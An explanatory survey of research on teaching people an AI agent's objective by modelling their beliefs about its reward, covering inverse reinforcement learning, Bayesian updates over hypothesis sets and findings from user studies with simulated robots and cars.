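# Teaching a person an AI agent's objective by modelling what they believe about its reward

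## What does it mean to teach someone an agent's objective?

An AI agent such as a self-driving car or a rescue robot chooses its actions to score well on an objective, which its designers wrote down or which it learned from data. The people who work with the agent rarely see that objective, so they infer it from what the agent does and use what they inferred to predict its next move. Researchers in human-robot interaction and explainable AI have built programs that try to correct people's mistaken beliefs about the objective. The set-up has three parties: the *agent*, which has the objective; the *user*, who is learning it; and the *teacher*, a separate algorithm that estimates what the user currently believes and selects examples of the agent's behaviour to show.

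Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn. It brakes suddenly and merges behind another car, because its objective puts far more weight on safety than on speed. A passenger who knows this expects the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, describes a worse case, in which a safety driver wrongly trusts the car to handle an emergency and so doesn't take the wheel. People get better at predicting a car by riding in it, but how fast they improve depends on which situations the car happens to meet, and Huang thinks a passenger might need hours or even days. A teacher that can choose the situations might shorten that time.

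### The task, the policy and the reward

Most of this research describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP) with five parts, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, γ). The simulated rescue robot in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) illustrates each part. The robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid that may contain a fire, debris, a patient, a hospital and a pond.

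- *S* is the set of states. A state describes the whole situation: the square the robot stands on and which of the five landmarks are present. That makes 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 states.
- *A* is the set of actions. This robot has four: up, down, left and right.
- *T* holds the transitions. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.
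- *R* is the reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each action in each state. Here the number is positive when the robot finishes a sub-task in the right order and negative when it enters the pond.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, so an early reward is worth more than a late one.

The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ and so on. MDPs can also describe problems that aren't set on a grid. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes golf as an MDP. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke gives a reward of −1.

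A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, π(*s*) = *a*. An optimal policy collects the most reward the task allows. Qian and Unhelkar make no assumption about where the policy came from, so their agent could follow rules a programmer wrote by hand. Huang and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the car optimises its reward perfectly. This is useful because the reward is a reliable guide only to an agent that acts on it.

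Designers often build the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of what happens: *R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … The simulated car in the 2017 study has five features, which are closeness to the other car (weight −64), acceleration (−0.1), departure from its starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from its goal (−0.5). All five are penalties, and cars differ in how they trade them off. The closeness feature runs on a different scale from the other four, so its weight can't be compared directly with theirs, and Huang and colleagues describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about other traffic. A weighted sum can still represent complex objectives, because a feature can itself be as complicated as the designer likes.

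### Why the reward is the thing to learn

The car's reward consists of five numbers, and a user who understands them roughly can work out what the car would do at a junction new to them both. The user could in principle memorise the policy instead, but for the rescue robot that means 3,200 entries, and a recycling robot in the same study has about 80,000 states. Nobody can list the states of real traffic. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point about machines that learn rewards, describing a reward as a succinct form of an agent's preferences that stays useful when the situation changes somewhat.

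To predict what an agent will do from its reward, the user must already know which actions are possible and what they lead to. Qian and Unhelkar assume that the user knows the states, actions and transitions completely, and Huang and colleagues assume that the user knows which features matter. Both assumptions are reasonable in a small simulation but less so on a real road.

Huang and colleagues want users to gain a qualitative sense of the trade-offs in a car's reward, such as whether the car will give up time to keep its distance. They do not expect users to write down the equation or even to put the correct number on a given manoeuvre. They therefore test prediction in the driving study by showing a participant four possible paths through a new traffic scene and asking which one the car would take. Qian and Unhelkar define a user's knowledge as the share of states, from 0 to 1, in which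 the user correctly predicts the agent's action.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, with the roles swapped

Inferring the reward behind an agent's behaviour is an established problem in machine learning, called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). It is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the task is to find a policy that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the standard algorithms for IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

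In IRL, a machine usually learns from a person's demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Few people could write down exactly how they weigh speed against safety, but they can drive while a program observes them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), starts with a household robot that observes someone in the morning and infers that they want coffee.

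Teaching a person an agent's objective reverses this process. The agent supplies the behaviour and the human infers the objective from it. The machine's remaining task is to choose which behaviour to show the human.

Baker and colleagues propose that people infer objectives in something like this way. An observer assumes the other party acts more or less efficiently towards a goal, and uses that assumption to infer the goal from the actions. In three experiments, they showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and compared the viewers' judgements about goals and next moves with the predictions of models based on this idea. The results supported it, though in a setting the researchers call simplified. They also cite earlier studies in which infants of six to twelve months expected a moving shape to keep taking the efficient route to its goal after the obstacles had changed.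 This is decent support for the general idea but weaker support for its use in teaching systems, because guessing which corner of a maze a figure is heading for is much easier than judging how five penalties are weighted against each other.

The swap also raises a difficulty because, unlike a program, a passenger can't check whether a path is exactly optimal for a given reward. Huang and colleagues built their study around that inexactness.

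One result from the older direction carries over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting efficiently is not, in general, the best way to teach an observer. In their navigation example, the expert heads straight for the best spot on the map, and the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A demonstration that covers both high-value spots earns the demonstrator less reward but gives the robot a much better map. In Huang and colleagues' approach, the car always drives optimally, and the teacher makes its behaviour informative by choosing the traffic scene.

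### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

The choice of scene matters because many rewards produce the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe a car on a highway with nobody near it, which keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit. A cautious car and an aggressive one would both do this, since the weight on distance from other cars makes no difference when there are no other cars. A user watching this scene can't tell which kind of car it is. They can tell more when there is a second car in the next lane, because the agent must then either speed up and cut in ahead or slow down and merge behind.

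Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight, for example, changes none of the agent's choices. The rest can cause errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, the remaining ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from. That guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes. The theorems concern algorithms, but the problem matters for people too, because they learn an agent's reward in order to predict what it will do in new environments.

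Huang gives a small example in which a robot on a grid earns 10 for reaching a dark blue square and 1 for a light blue one, and loses 10 for entering a grey square. The observer doesn't know which blue square is worth more, or whether grey squares carry a penalty. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps in, and the observer learns nothing about grey. If it starts beside the light blue square, it passes that square up and detours around the grey squares to the dark blue one, which shows the observer that dark blue is worth more and that grey squares carry a penalty.

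Seeing an agent in more varied environments also helps in theory. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward, but they show that combining environments reduces the ambiguity for agents whose choices include some randomness. A learner may not need to remove all the ambiguity. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward, yet the policy it learns performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. Similarly, a user doesn't need to know the exact weights if the remaining candidates imply the same behaviour in the situations the user will face.

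### Belief and Bayes' rule

Several rewards can fit what a user has seen, so it would be misleading to assume the user has one definite idea of the agent. Teaching systems instead use a *hypothesis set*, a list of candidate rewards or of the policies that follow from them, and give each candidate a probability. Those probabilities are the user's *belief*. This method comes from Bayesian IRL, in which Ramachandran and Amir had a machine combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. Huang uses it to model the human observer, and so, more recently, does *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025). In all such systems, the probabilities are the teacher's estimate of what the user believes, and the user isn't assumed to think in numbers.

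An *instruction* is one piece of teaching, usually a state together with the action that the agent takes there. The teacher predicts its effect with Bayes' rule. In words: take how strongly the user held a hypothesis before, multiply it by how probable the instruction would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, with *b* for the old belief, *b*′ for the new one, *e* for a hypothesis and *I* for the instruction:

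*b*′(*e*) = Pr(*I* | *e*) · *b*(*e*) / Σ Pr(*I* | *e*′) · *b*(*e*′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis *e*′ in the set. The term Pr(*I* | *e*) is the *likelihood*. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes one way to get it: imagine the agent planning for a given goal, and count an action as likelier the better it serves that goal. Researchers disagree about which version of this fits real people.

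Some made-up numbers for the car show how the rule works. Suppose a passenger gives "cautious" and "aggressive" a probability of 0.5 each. Driving at the speed limit on the empty road is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihoods cancel and the belief stays at 0.5, which is the ambiguity described earlier. Then the car cuts in ahead of someone. If that has a likelihood of 0.8 under "aggressive" and 0.2 under "cautious", the belief in "aggressive" becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second passenger, who started at only 0.1 for "aggressive", sees the same manoeuvre and ends at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so they still think the car is probably cautious.

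### Two users who are wrong in different ways

Differences of this kind between users are what personalised teaching tries to exploit, and a small invented example makes them easier to follow. It simplifies Qian and Unhelkar's rescue robot, whose real order of work is fire, debris, patient, hospital. In the invented version there are three possible tasks, a fire, a patient and some debris, and the fact to be learned is that the robot always goes to the fire first. A user weighs three hypotheses:

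| Hypothesis | User P | User Q |
|---|---|---|
| H1: fire first (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H2: patient first, then fire, then debris | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| H3: nearest task first | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The wrong hypotheses are plausible. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that a user might expect their robot to do the closest task first, or to fetch the patient first because it is driving an ambulance.

Both users give the true hypothesis a probability of 0.2. Huang scores a user's mental model only by this probability, so both get the same score. But they still differ in what they expect the robot to do in a particular scene. All four scenes below contain a fire, so the robot always heads for the fire. The last two columns give the probability that each user assigns to this.

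| Scene | H1 predicts | H2 predicts | H3 predicts | P expects "fire" | Q expects "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire nearest, no patient | fire | fire | fire | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fire nearest, patient farther off | fire | patient | fire | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Debris nearest, fire farther off, no patient | fire | fire | debris | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Patient nearest, fire farther off | fire | patient | patient | 0.2 | 0.2 |

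The first scene is this robot's empty road, where every hypothesis leads to the same answer. In the last scene, P and Q are both badly and equally wrong. They differ in the middle two, because P is wrong mostly when there is a patient to rescue and Q mostly when something else is closer than the fire. Each user puts an average of 0.6 on the right answer over the four scenes, so the average hides this difference. The *knowledge gap* is the difference between what a particular user believes about the agent and what is true of it. P's gap is mainly a mistaken belief about the priority of patients, while Q's is mainly a mistaken belief about the role of distance.

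The size of the task is a poor guide to how wide the gap will be. Qian and Unhelkar had 24 participants learn about three simulated robots. Many understood the recycling robot quickly, although it has about 80,000 states, while a number found a navigation robot with only 400 states the hardest of the three. The researchers tentatively suggest that this was because the navigation robot sometimes drove backwards and people had expected it to go forwards.

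## Where does the list of the user's possible beliefs come from?

The example of users P and Q supplied three hypotheses about their robot. With a real user, the designers of the teaching system have to write that list before the first instruction. Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses already on the list, so a belief the designers left off stays at zero probability whatever the user does. The designers must decide what form a hypothesis takes and where to get the candidates.

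### Rewards or policies

Huang and colleagues define each hypothesis about the user's beliefs as a reward, given by a set of weights for the car's five features. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) define hypotheses as policies. Their system, Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), quizzes users and then picks examples to suit them. Qian and Unhelkar combine the two approaches by computing the optimal policy for each candidate reward and treating those policies as what the user might believe.

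Policies match what examples can show, since no series of examples can separate rewards that always lead to the same behaviour. Researchers call the set of rewards that share an optimal policy its *behavioural equivalence class*, and Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, give the conditions for belonging to it. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent collects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π* from then on. A set of weights *w* belongs to the class if, for every state *s* and every alternative action *a*′,

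*w* · (μ(*s*, π*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *a*′)) ≥ 0

These inequalities mean that an agent with weights *w* would never gain by departing from the policy. Each one rules out half of the possible weights, and the class consists of the weights that satisfy all of them.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) taught people about a delivery robot on a grid that loses points for every move and extra points for crossing mud. Suppose each move loses 1 point, and compare a robot that loses an extra 2.5 points for mud with one that loses an extra 3.5 (both numbers are invented). On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves. When a single mud patch lies in the way, both robots will accept two extra moves to avoid it but not four, so their policies are identical on such maps. A list of policies has one entry for the pair, while a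 list of rewards has two, and no example from these maps can show the user which of the two rewards is correct.

The policy list is less useful than the weights when the map changes. If the direct route crosses three mud patches and the way round adds eight moves, the mud penalty is 7.5 for one robot and 10.5 for the other, so the first drives through and the second goes round. The weights predict this difference, but a policy worked out for the one-patch maps has no entry for the new map. A policy also leaves out the reason for the behaviour. A user may expect the rescue robot to go to a nearby patient because patients matter most or because the patient is nearby, and the policy entry for that state is the same either way.

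On the other hand, a policy can represent expectations that make little sense as a reward. *Grounding Insight* (2026), which examines what people say about agents that are still learning, quotes an observer who thought the robot "seems to be making its decisions randomly". A policy that gives every action an equal chance captures this expectation. A reward that captured it would have to be zero everywhere, making all actions equally good. Lee and colleagues deliberately exclude the all-zero reward by requiring every set of weights to have length 1.

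It is also unclear whether people think about an agent's behaviour in terms of rewards. Lage and colleagues showed 147 online participants examples of an agent's behaviour, asked them to predict its actions in other states, and asked how they had decided. Some saw a simulated HIV treatment, in which the agent reads six blood markers and switches two drugs on or off. In this group, 78% described looking for the most similar example and copying its action, which requires no idea of a goal, and only one person described reasoning from what a treatment was for. Of the other participants, who saw an agent crossing a grid of coloured tiles, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described copying.

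In the grid task, people who described a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, against 27% for those who described copying. The groups were small (20 and 11 people), and people who predict well may be better at explaining themselves. But Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, also found that participants who reasoned from rewards predicted best. Reward hypotheses therefore seem reasonable for simple navigation, but weaker for tasks like drug dosing, where most people can't predict what an action will lead to.

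### Asking users

Qian and Unhelkar compare three sources of candidate beliefs: surveys, demonstrations by users, and sampled reward functions. Surveys have the advantage of drawing answers from the people who will use the agent. First responders know things about rescue work that a programmer may not, and their expectations of a rescue robot will vary with that knowledge.

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar considered asking users to describe their beliefs directly but decided against it. They found that users often don't understand the robot well enough beforehand to put a belief into words, and that even when they can, the words are hard to convert into policies and probabilities. For example, "It will fetch the patient first" leaves open whether the robot would cross the whole map to do so and what it would do afterwards, while a policy has to specify what the robot does in every state.

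The written answers that Lage and colleagues collected support this. In the grid task, 58% were too vague to show whether the person had been copying examples or inferring a goal, which is a much coarser question than what the weights are. One of the clearer answers was that the computer seemed to be always working towards a blue square, but even this doesn't show what the agent would give up to get there.

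The results may also depend on how the researchers ask. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop description, lists interviews, thinking aloud, "teach-back" (the user explains the system to someone else), prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. Two teams using different methods could get different hypothesis sets from the same users.

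Designers could avoid surveying every new group of users if they had a catalogue of common mistakes. Narayan describes how McLaren and colleagues took known misconceptions from research on teaching decimals and applied the faulty rules to problems to get realistic wrong answers. One such misconception is that a number with more digits is larger, so 0.34 is larger than 0.9. A misconception this definite is easy to formalise.

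For AI agents, *Grounding Insight* draws on an open dataset of 816 statements by people watching agents learn and 204 statements about how they intended to teach the agents. Observers commonly misread exploration as aimlessness or a failure to learn. They also often conclude, mistakenly, that the agent has its sub-goals in the wrong order of priority. A belief about priorities is easy to express as a candidate reward because it only requires different weights, but "It didn't learn anything" is a belief about the learning process and doesn't belong in a list of objectives.

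Other misconceptions are about how to use the agent rather than about its objective. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a usability study of people who had never used an AI agent. Some participants thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole task. Participants mostly formed their beliefs from the outcomes they saw during use, so a survey before the first session might have found few beliefs.

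### Letting users show what they expect

Users can act out the behaviour they expect instead of describing it, for example by steering the robot by remote control. An imitation-learning algorithm, which learns a policy from examples of behaviour, then produces a candidate. Nobody has to translate words into mathematics, and the candidate is already a policy.

Qian and Unhelkar warn that this may take a prohibitive amount of data, although they expect imitation learning to need less as it improves. In the rescue robot example, a user who demonstrates twenty routes of ten steps each visits at most 200 of the 3,200 states, or about 6%. The algorithm has to guess the other 94%, and the teacher will then treat those guesses as the user's beliefs.

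People may also struggle to produce the right demonstration. It should show how the user thinks the agent will behave, which may differ from how the user would do the job. Huang and colleagues ruled out asking participants to drive the way they thought the car would, because people "can drive like themselves, but not so easily like others". If a cautious driver tries to imitate an aggressive car and only half succeeds, the algorithm will infer that the driver expects the car to drive moderately.

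This matters less on a grid, where a route is a short series of moves that takes no skill to perform. Lee and colleagues had participants predict the robot's whole route through six new maps. Such answers are short demonstrations, but they also resemble the quiz questions a teacher uses to find out what a particular user believes.

### Sampling reward functions

Sampling produces the list without involving users. The designers choose the features, a program generates sets of weights, and a standard planning algorithm computes the policy for each set. Huang and colleagues drew their weights uniformly at random. Each candidate is mathematically exact from the start, and running the procedure takes only computer time. But the list contains whatever the designers thought of, and nothing in the procedure connects it to what users think.

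The comparison below is a rough one, since Qian and Unhelkar weigh the sources in words and give no measurements.

| Source | Cost to the designers | Coverage of real beliefs | Precision | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | High: someone has to formalise each answer | Good, including beliefs the designers would not have guessed | Low | Moderate |
| Demonstrations | High: much data to collect and fit | Good where the user gave demonstrations, guesswork elsewhere | High in the demonstrated states only | High |
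| Sampled rewards | Low: computation only | Limited to the features and weights the designers chose | Exact | None |

Sampling may look better in experiments than it would in ordinary use, because researchers often remove the preconceptions that a sampled list would miss. Narayan showed participants yellow squares in place of mud and green hexagons in place of recharging stations. Lee and colleagues also hid what the objects stood for. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease and the drugs, and chose their two tasks partly because people would have fewer expectations about them than about Pac-Man. Someone who sees a yellow square has little reason to expect anything of it, so a broad spread of sampled weights describes their belief fairly well. Qian and Unhelkar's experiment is an exception, because it used a recognisable fire, patient and hospital, which people already have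 opinions about.

### Permuting the true weights

Qian and Unhelkar used sampling in their own experiments, in a simple form. They took the agent's true weights and shuffled them among the features:

*E* = { Σ *vᵢfᵢ* : *v* is a permutation of *w* }

Here *w* is the list of true weights, *v* is the same list in some order, and *fᵢ* is the *i*-th feature. They then computed the policy for each shuffled reward.

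The delivery robot example is small enough to show the whole result, although Lee and colleagues did not build their own set this way. The robot's reward has three features, with weights in the proportion −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for each move. These three weights can be assigned to the three features in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

| Mud | Recharging | Each move | What a user with this belief expects |
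|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.5 | −1 | The true robot: makes short detours around mud, likes to recharge |
| −1 | 3.5 | −3 | Drives straight through mud, likes to recharge |
| 3.5 | −3 | −1 | Seeks out mud, avoids recharging |
| 3.5 | −1 | −3 | Seeks out mud if it is close, slightly avoids recharging |
| −3 | −1 | 3.5 | Puts off the delivery, because every move pays |
| −1 | −3 | 3.5 | Puts off the delivery and avoids recharging most of all |

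Only the first two rows describe something a sensible person might believe. It would be odd for a robot to earn a reward for wasting moves, and Lee and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that people start out expecting each move to reduce the robot's reward.

The table also lacks some ordinary beliefs. A user may well think that the penalty for mud is ten times the penalty for a move. Lee and colleagues' running example is a user who has learned that mud is penalised but not how heavily, and who therefore expects too long a detour. No permutation can represent this user, because the only weights available are −3, 3.5 and −1.

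Permutation also misses any feature that the designers did not list. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although according to the instructions only tile colour mattered. If the designers anticipated this mistake, they could add "distance from the centre" as a feature with a true weight of 0, and shuffling would then give it each of the other weights in turn. But every extra feature makes the list of possible beliefs longer. Five features with different weights have 120 permutations and eight have 40,320, and each permutation requires its own policy.

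### How long the lists are

The hypothesis sets in Qian and Unhelkar's experiments were short.

| Robot | States | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 3,200 | 25 |
| Navigation | 400 | 32 |
| Recycling | about 80,000 | 24 |

The length of the list depends on how many goals or features the designers vary, and hardly at all on the size of the map. The recycling robot has 200 times as many states as the navigation robot but fewer candidates. Size would matter far more if the designers listed policies directly. The navigation robot has four actions in each of 400 states, which allows 4⁴⁰⁰ different policies, a number with 241 digits. Starting from possible objectives narrows these to the few dozen that someone might plausibly believe in.

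Qian, Huang and Unhelkar explain how they get such counts for slightly different versions of two of the robots. Their rescue robot has 1,600 states and up to four tasks: putting out a fire, clearing debris, dropping off a first-aid kit and collecting medicine. It can do the four tasks in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, and each order is one candidate policy. The 2022 article does not derive its own figure of 25. Those 25 are probably a selection, because shuffling five different weights among the five landmarks, including the pond, would have given 120 candidates, some of them with a robot that heads for the water.

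There are five doors, and the navigation robot goes to the nearest odd-numbered one. The user may or may not believe that each door is a possible destination, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Permuting the true pattern (yes, no, yes, no, yes) gives only 10, all with exactly three destinations. Permutation therefore misses the belief that the robot always goes to door 2, which has only one destination.

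Even the 32 combinations vary only the destination. None of them represents a user who is right about the doors but thinks the robot never drives backwards, the mistake that may have made this robot so hard to learn.

For very small tasks, designers can write the candidate beliefs by hand. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar did so for a practice task in which a drone on a three-by-three grid delivers parcels to green houses and avoids red ones. Their four candidates are that the drone is aiming for the green house, the red house, both or neither.

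### Lists that can change

Lee and colleagues deal with missing weights by letting the candidates range over a continuous space. They represent the user's belief with a *particle filter*, a collection of sample points, each of which is one possible set of weights. Because every set has length 1, the points for a robot with three features lie on the surface of a sphere. If a user thinks the penalty for mud is ten times the penalty for a move, the weights for that belief are also on the sphere, and some particle is probably close to them.

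The cloud also changes during teaching, whereas Huang and colleagues keep the same candidates throughout and only adjust their probabilities. After each demonstration or test answer, the program calculates the effective number of particles, 1 / Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the probability of particle *i*. This is 1,000 for a thousand equally probable particles, but only 10 if ten of them share all the probability equally. When the number falls too low, the program draws a new set of particles in proportion to their probabilities, which concentrates the cloud on beliefs the user might still hold. If the user's answers conflict too strongly with the whole cloud, the program resets the filter.

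This covers weights of any size, but the designers still supply the features. Lee and colleagues told participants which features counted before the teaching began. That is a sensible control, but it means their results can't show how well the method works for someone who is watching the wrong feature.

### Do simulated users make real mistakes?

Researchers usually try a teaching system on simulated users before they recruit people. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar created six simulated users for each task. Some gave a single policy a probability of 0.7, and the others gave two policies 0.35 each. All of these policies came from the candidate list, so the simulations can test only whether the program finds a belief that is on the list, not whether the list covers what people believe.

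The researchers told 33 real participants the robot's aim in words. In the rescue task, the program identified the matching policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for 7 more. In the navigation task, it identified the matching policy for 2 people and a nearly identical one for 12 more. The shortfall doesn't prove that participants held beliefs outside the set, because inattention may explain part of it. On the evidence they have, the researchers call their assumption about the candidate set "not a strong assumption", though they accept that it may not always hold. The navigation results support that view only weakly.

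Lage and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they put the same test questions to people and to simulated learners. In the HIV task, simulated learners given examples that suited the way they reasoned predicted 67% to 78% of the actions correctly, while people predicted 33% to 45%. In the grid task, the ranges were 78% to 100% for simulated learners and 37% to 38% for people. When the examples in the grid task did not suit the simulated learners, their scores fell to between 11% and 22%. The researchers suggest that people's scores differed from the simulated learners' partly because people attend to different features. Results from simulation alone need to be read with this difference in mind, including those of the reward-based method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), whose developers plan to run studies with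 people next.

With language models, designers might not need to fix the list in advance. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should track, over a conversation, what the user knows and may have misunderstood, and choose its explanations accordingly. Such a record could include "thinks the agent is heading for the centre of the screen" even if no designer had foreseen that belief. However, the proposal is about helping people understand the language model itself, not the reward of a separate agent. It also allows the record to remain implicit in the model, which would leave no candidate beliefs to inspect and no probabilities to update with Bayes' rule.

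## How does an instruction change what the user believes?

Once the designers have a hypothesis set, the teacher needs to predict how each example will shift the user's belief within it. Without its denominator, the Bayes' rule given earlier reads

*b*′(*e*) ∝ Pr(*I* | *e*) · *b*(*e*)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Everything the designers assume about how people learn from an example goes into the likelihood, Pr(*I* | *e*). Qian and Unhelkar use a simple version of it, the probability πₑ(*a* | *s*) that hypothesis *e* gives to the action *a* shown in state *s*.

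### One example, worked through

In the earlier rescue example, the teacher shows user P state A, where the fire is nearest and the patient is farther off, and the robot drives to the fire. "Fire first" and "nearest task first" predict this move, but "patient first" doesn't. Suppose each hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to the move it predicts and 0.1 to the alternative (these numbers are also invented).

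| Hypothesis | Old belief | Likelihood of "fire" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fire first (true) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| H2: patient first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| H3: nearest task first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

P's belief in H1, the true hypothesis, has nearly doubled. P's belief in H3 has grown by the same factor, because the example fits both equally well, so the ratio of H1 to H3 is still two to three. P now considers H3 the most likely. If the teacher showed state A a hundred times, P's belief in H2 would fall almost to zero, but P's belief in H1 would never rise above 0.4.

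The example is truthful, but it also makes P worse at predicting one scene, in which debris is nearest, the fire is farther off and there is no patient. P gave 0.7 to the hypotheses that send the robot to the fire (H1 and H2) before the example and gives them 0.46 after it. P's average over the four scenes discussed earlier still rises from 0.6 to 0.68.

User Q, who started at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, learns less from the same example and ends at about 0.27 for H1. Q already gave the robot's move a probability of 0.66, while P gave it 0.50. Each user's belief in the truth is multiplied by 0.9 divided by the probability they gave the move, which is a factor of 1.8 for P and about 1.4 for Q. In this model, a user learns more from an example when they expected it less.

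The likelihood of 0.1 for H2 allows for mistakes, such as a robot sometimes going the wrong way or a user misjudging what H2 implies. With a likelihood of 0, P would drop H2, and no later update by Bayes' rule could bring it back. This happens in Qian and Unhelkar's model whenever a candidate policy allows only one action in each state, so they describe the update as pruning.

This likelihood probably overstates the evidence from longer examples. Qian and Unhelkar's teacher shows five consecutive steps at a time, and each step counts as an instruction. If H1 and H2 disagree about all five steps, the evidence against H2 is 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 from a single step. But someone who watches the robot drive five squares towards a fire probably sees one decision rather than five. Qian and Unhelkar leave estimating the likelihood from data to future research.

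### From a reward to a likelihood

If the hypotheses are rewards, the teacher must also work out how probable an action is under a given reward. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, whose paper on policy summarization appears in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, use a common formula called the softmax or Boltzmann model:

Pr(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(α*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(α*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

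Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under *R* if it takes action *a* now and acts well afterwards. The sum is over all available actions. The number α represents how reliably the user expects the agent to choose the best action. If the values of two actions differ by 1, an α of 2.2 gives the better action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If α is 0, every action is equally likely under every reward, so nothing the agent does could change the user's belief.

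Under the formula, the user also learns less from a choice when the actions are closer in value. With the same α of 2.2 but values only 0.1 apart, the better action gets a probability of about 0.55, so the user learns very little from seeing the agent choose it. This seems realistic, since people don't usually infer much from a choice that made almost no difference.

### Exact inference

As α grows, the likelihoods approach 1 for the best action and 0 for all the others. Huang and colleagues start from the extreme case, exact inference, in which the likelihood of an observed path is 1 if no other path would have earned more under hypothesis *e*, and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore rules out every reward under which the behaviour was not optimal. If all the candidate rewards were equally probable at the start, those that remain are still equally probable.

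When a reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality that defines the behavioural equivalence class rules out half of the possible weights and leaves the other half, called a *half-space*. A single demonstration supplies only the inequalities for the states it passes through.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for the delivery robot. The robot takes two extra steps to go round a mud patch. Write *m* for the weight on mud and *c* for the weight on each step, both of them negative. If the direct route takes *n* steps, it earns *nc* + *m*, while the detour earns (*n* + 2)*c*. The robot chose the detour, so

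(*n* + 2)*c* ≥ *nc* + *m*, which simplifies to *m* ≤ 2*c*

With *c* set at −1, the weight on mud must be −2 or lower, so the penalty for crossing mud is at least that of two steps. The example gives no upper limit, so a user could still think the penalty equals fifty steps. If the robot later drives through a patch that it could have avoided with four extra steps, the same calculation gives *m* ≥ 4*c*, so the penalty is at most that of four steps. The true penalty equals three steps, so two examples have brought the user close to it. Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is by how small a region of possible weights it leaves.

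In Huang and colleagues' driving task, the exact-inference model selected only one traffic scene to show the learner. In that scene, every wrong set of weights on the list produced a path at least slightly different from the true one, so a learner who could detect those differences would need no other example. The simulated exact learner did equally well with every other set of examples that the researchers tried, including a random one. Real passengers are unlikely to learn a car's priorities from one manoeuvre, or to learn equally well from any handful of them.

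### The alternatives a user has in mind

An example teaches something only by comparison with what the agent could have done instead. The delivery robot's detour is informative because the user can picture the direct route through the mud. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates these alternatives by taking each state along the path, changing the action there, and then letting the robot continue as it normally would.

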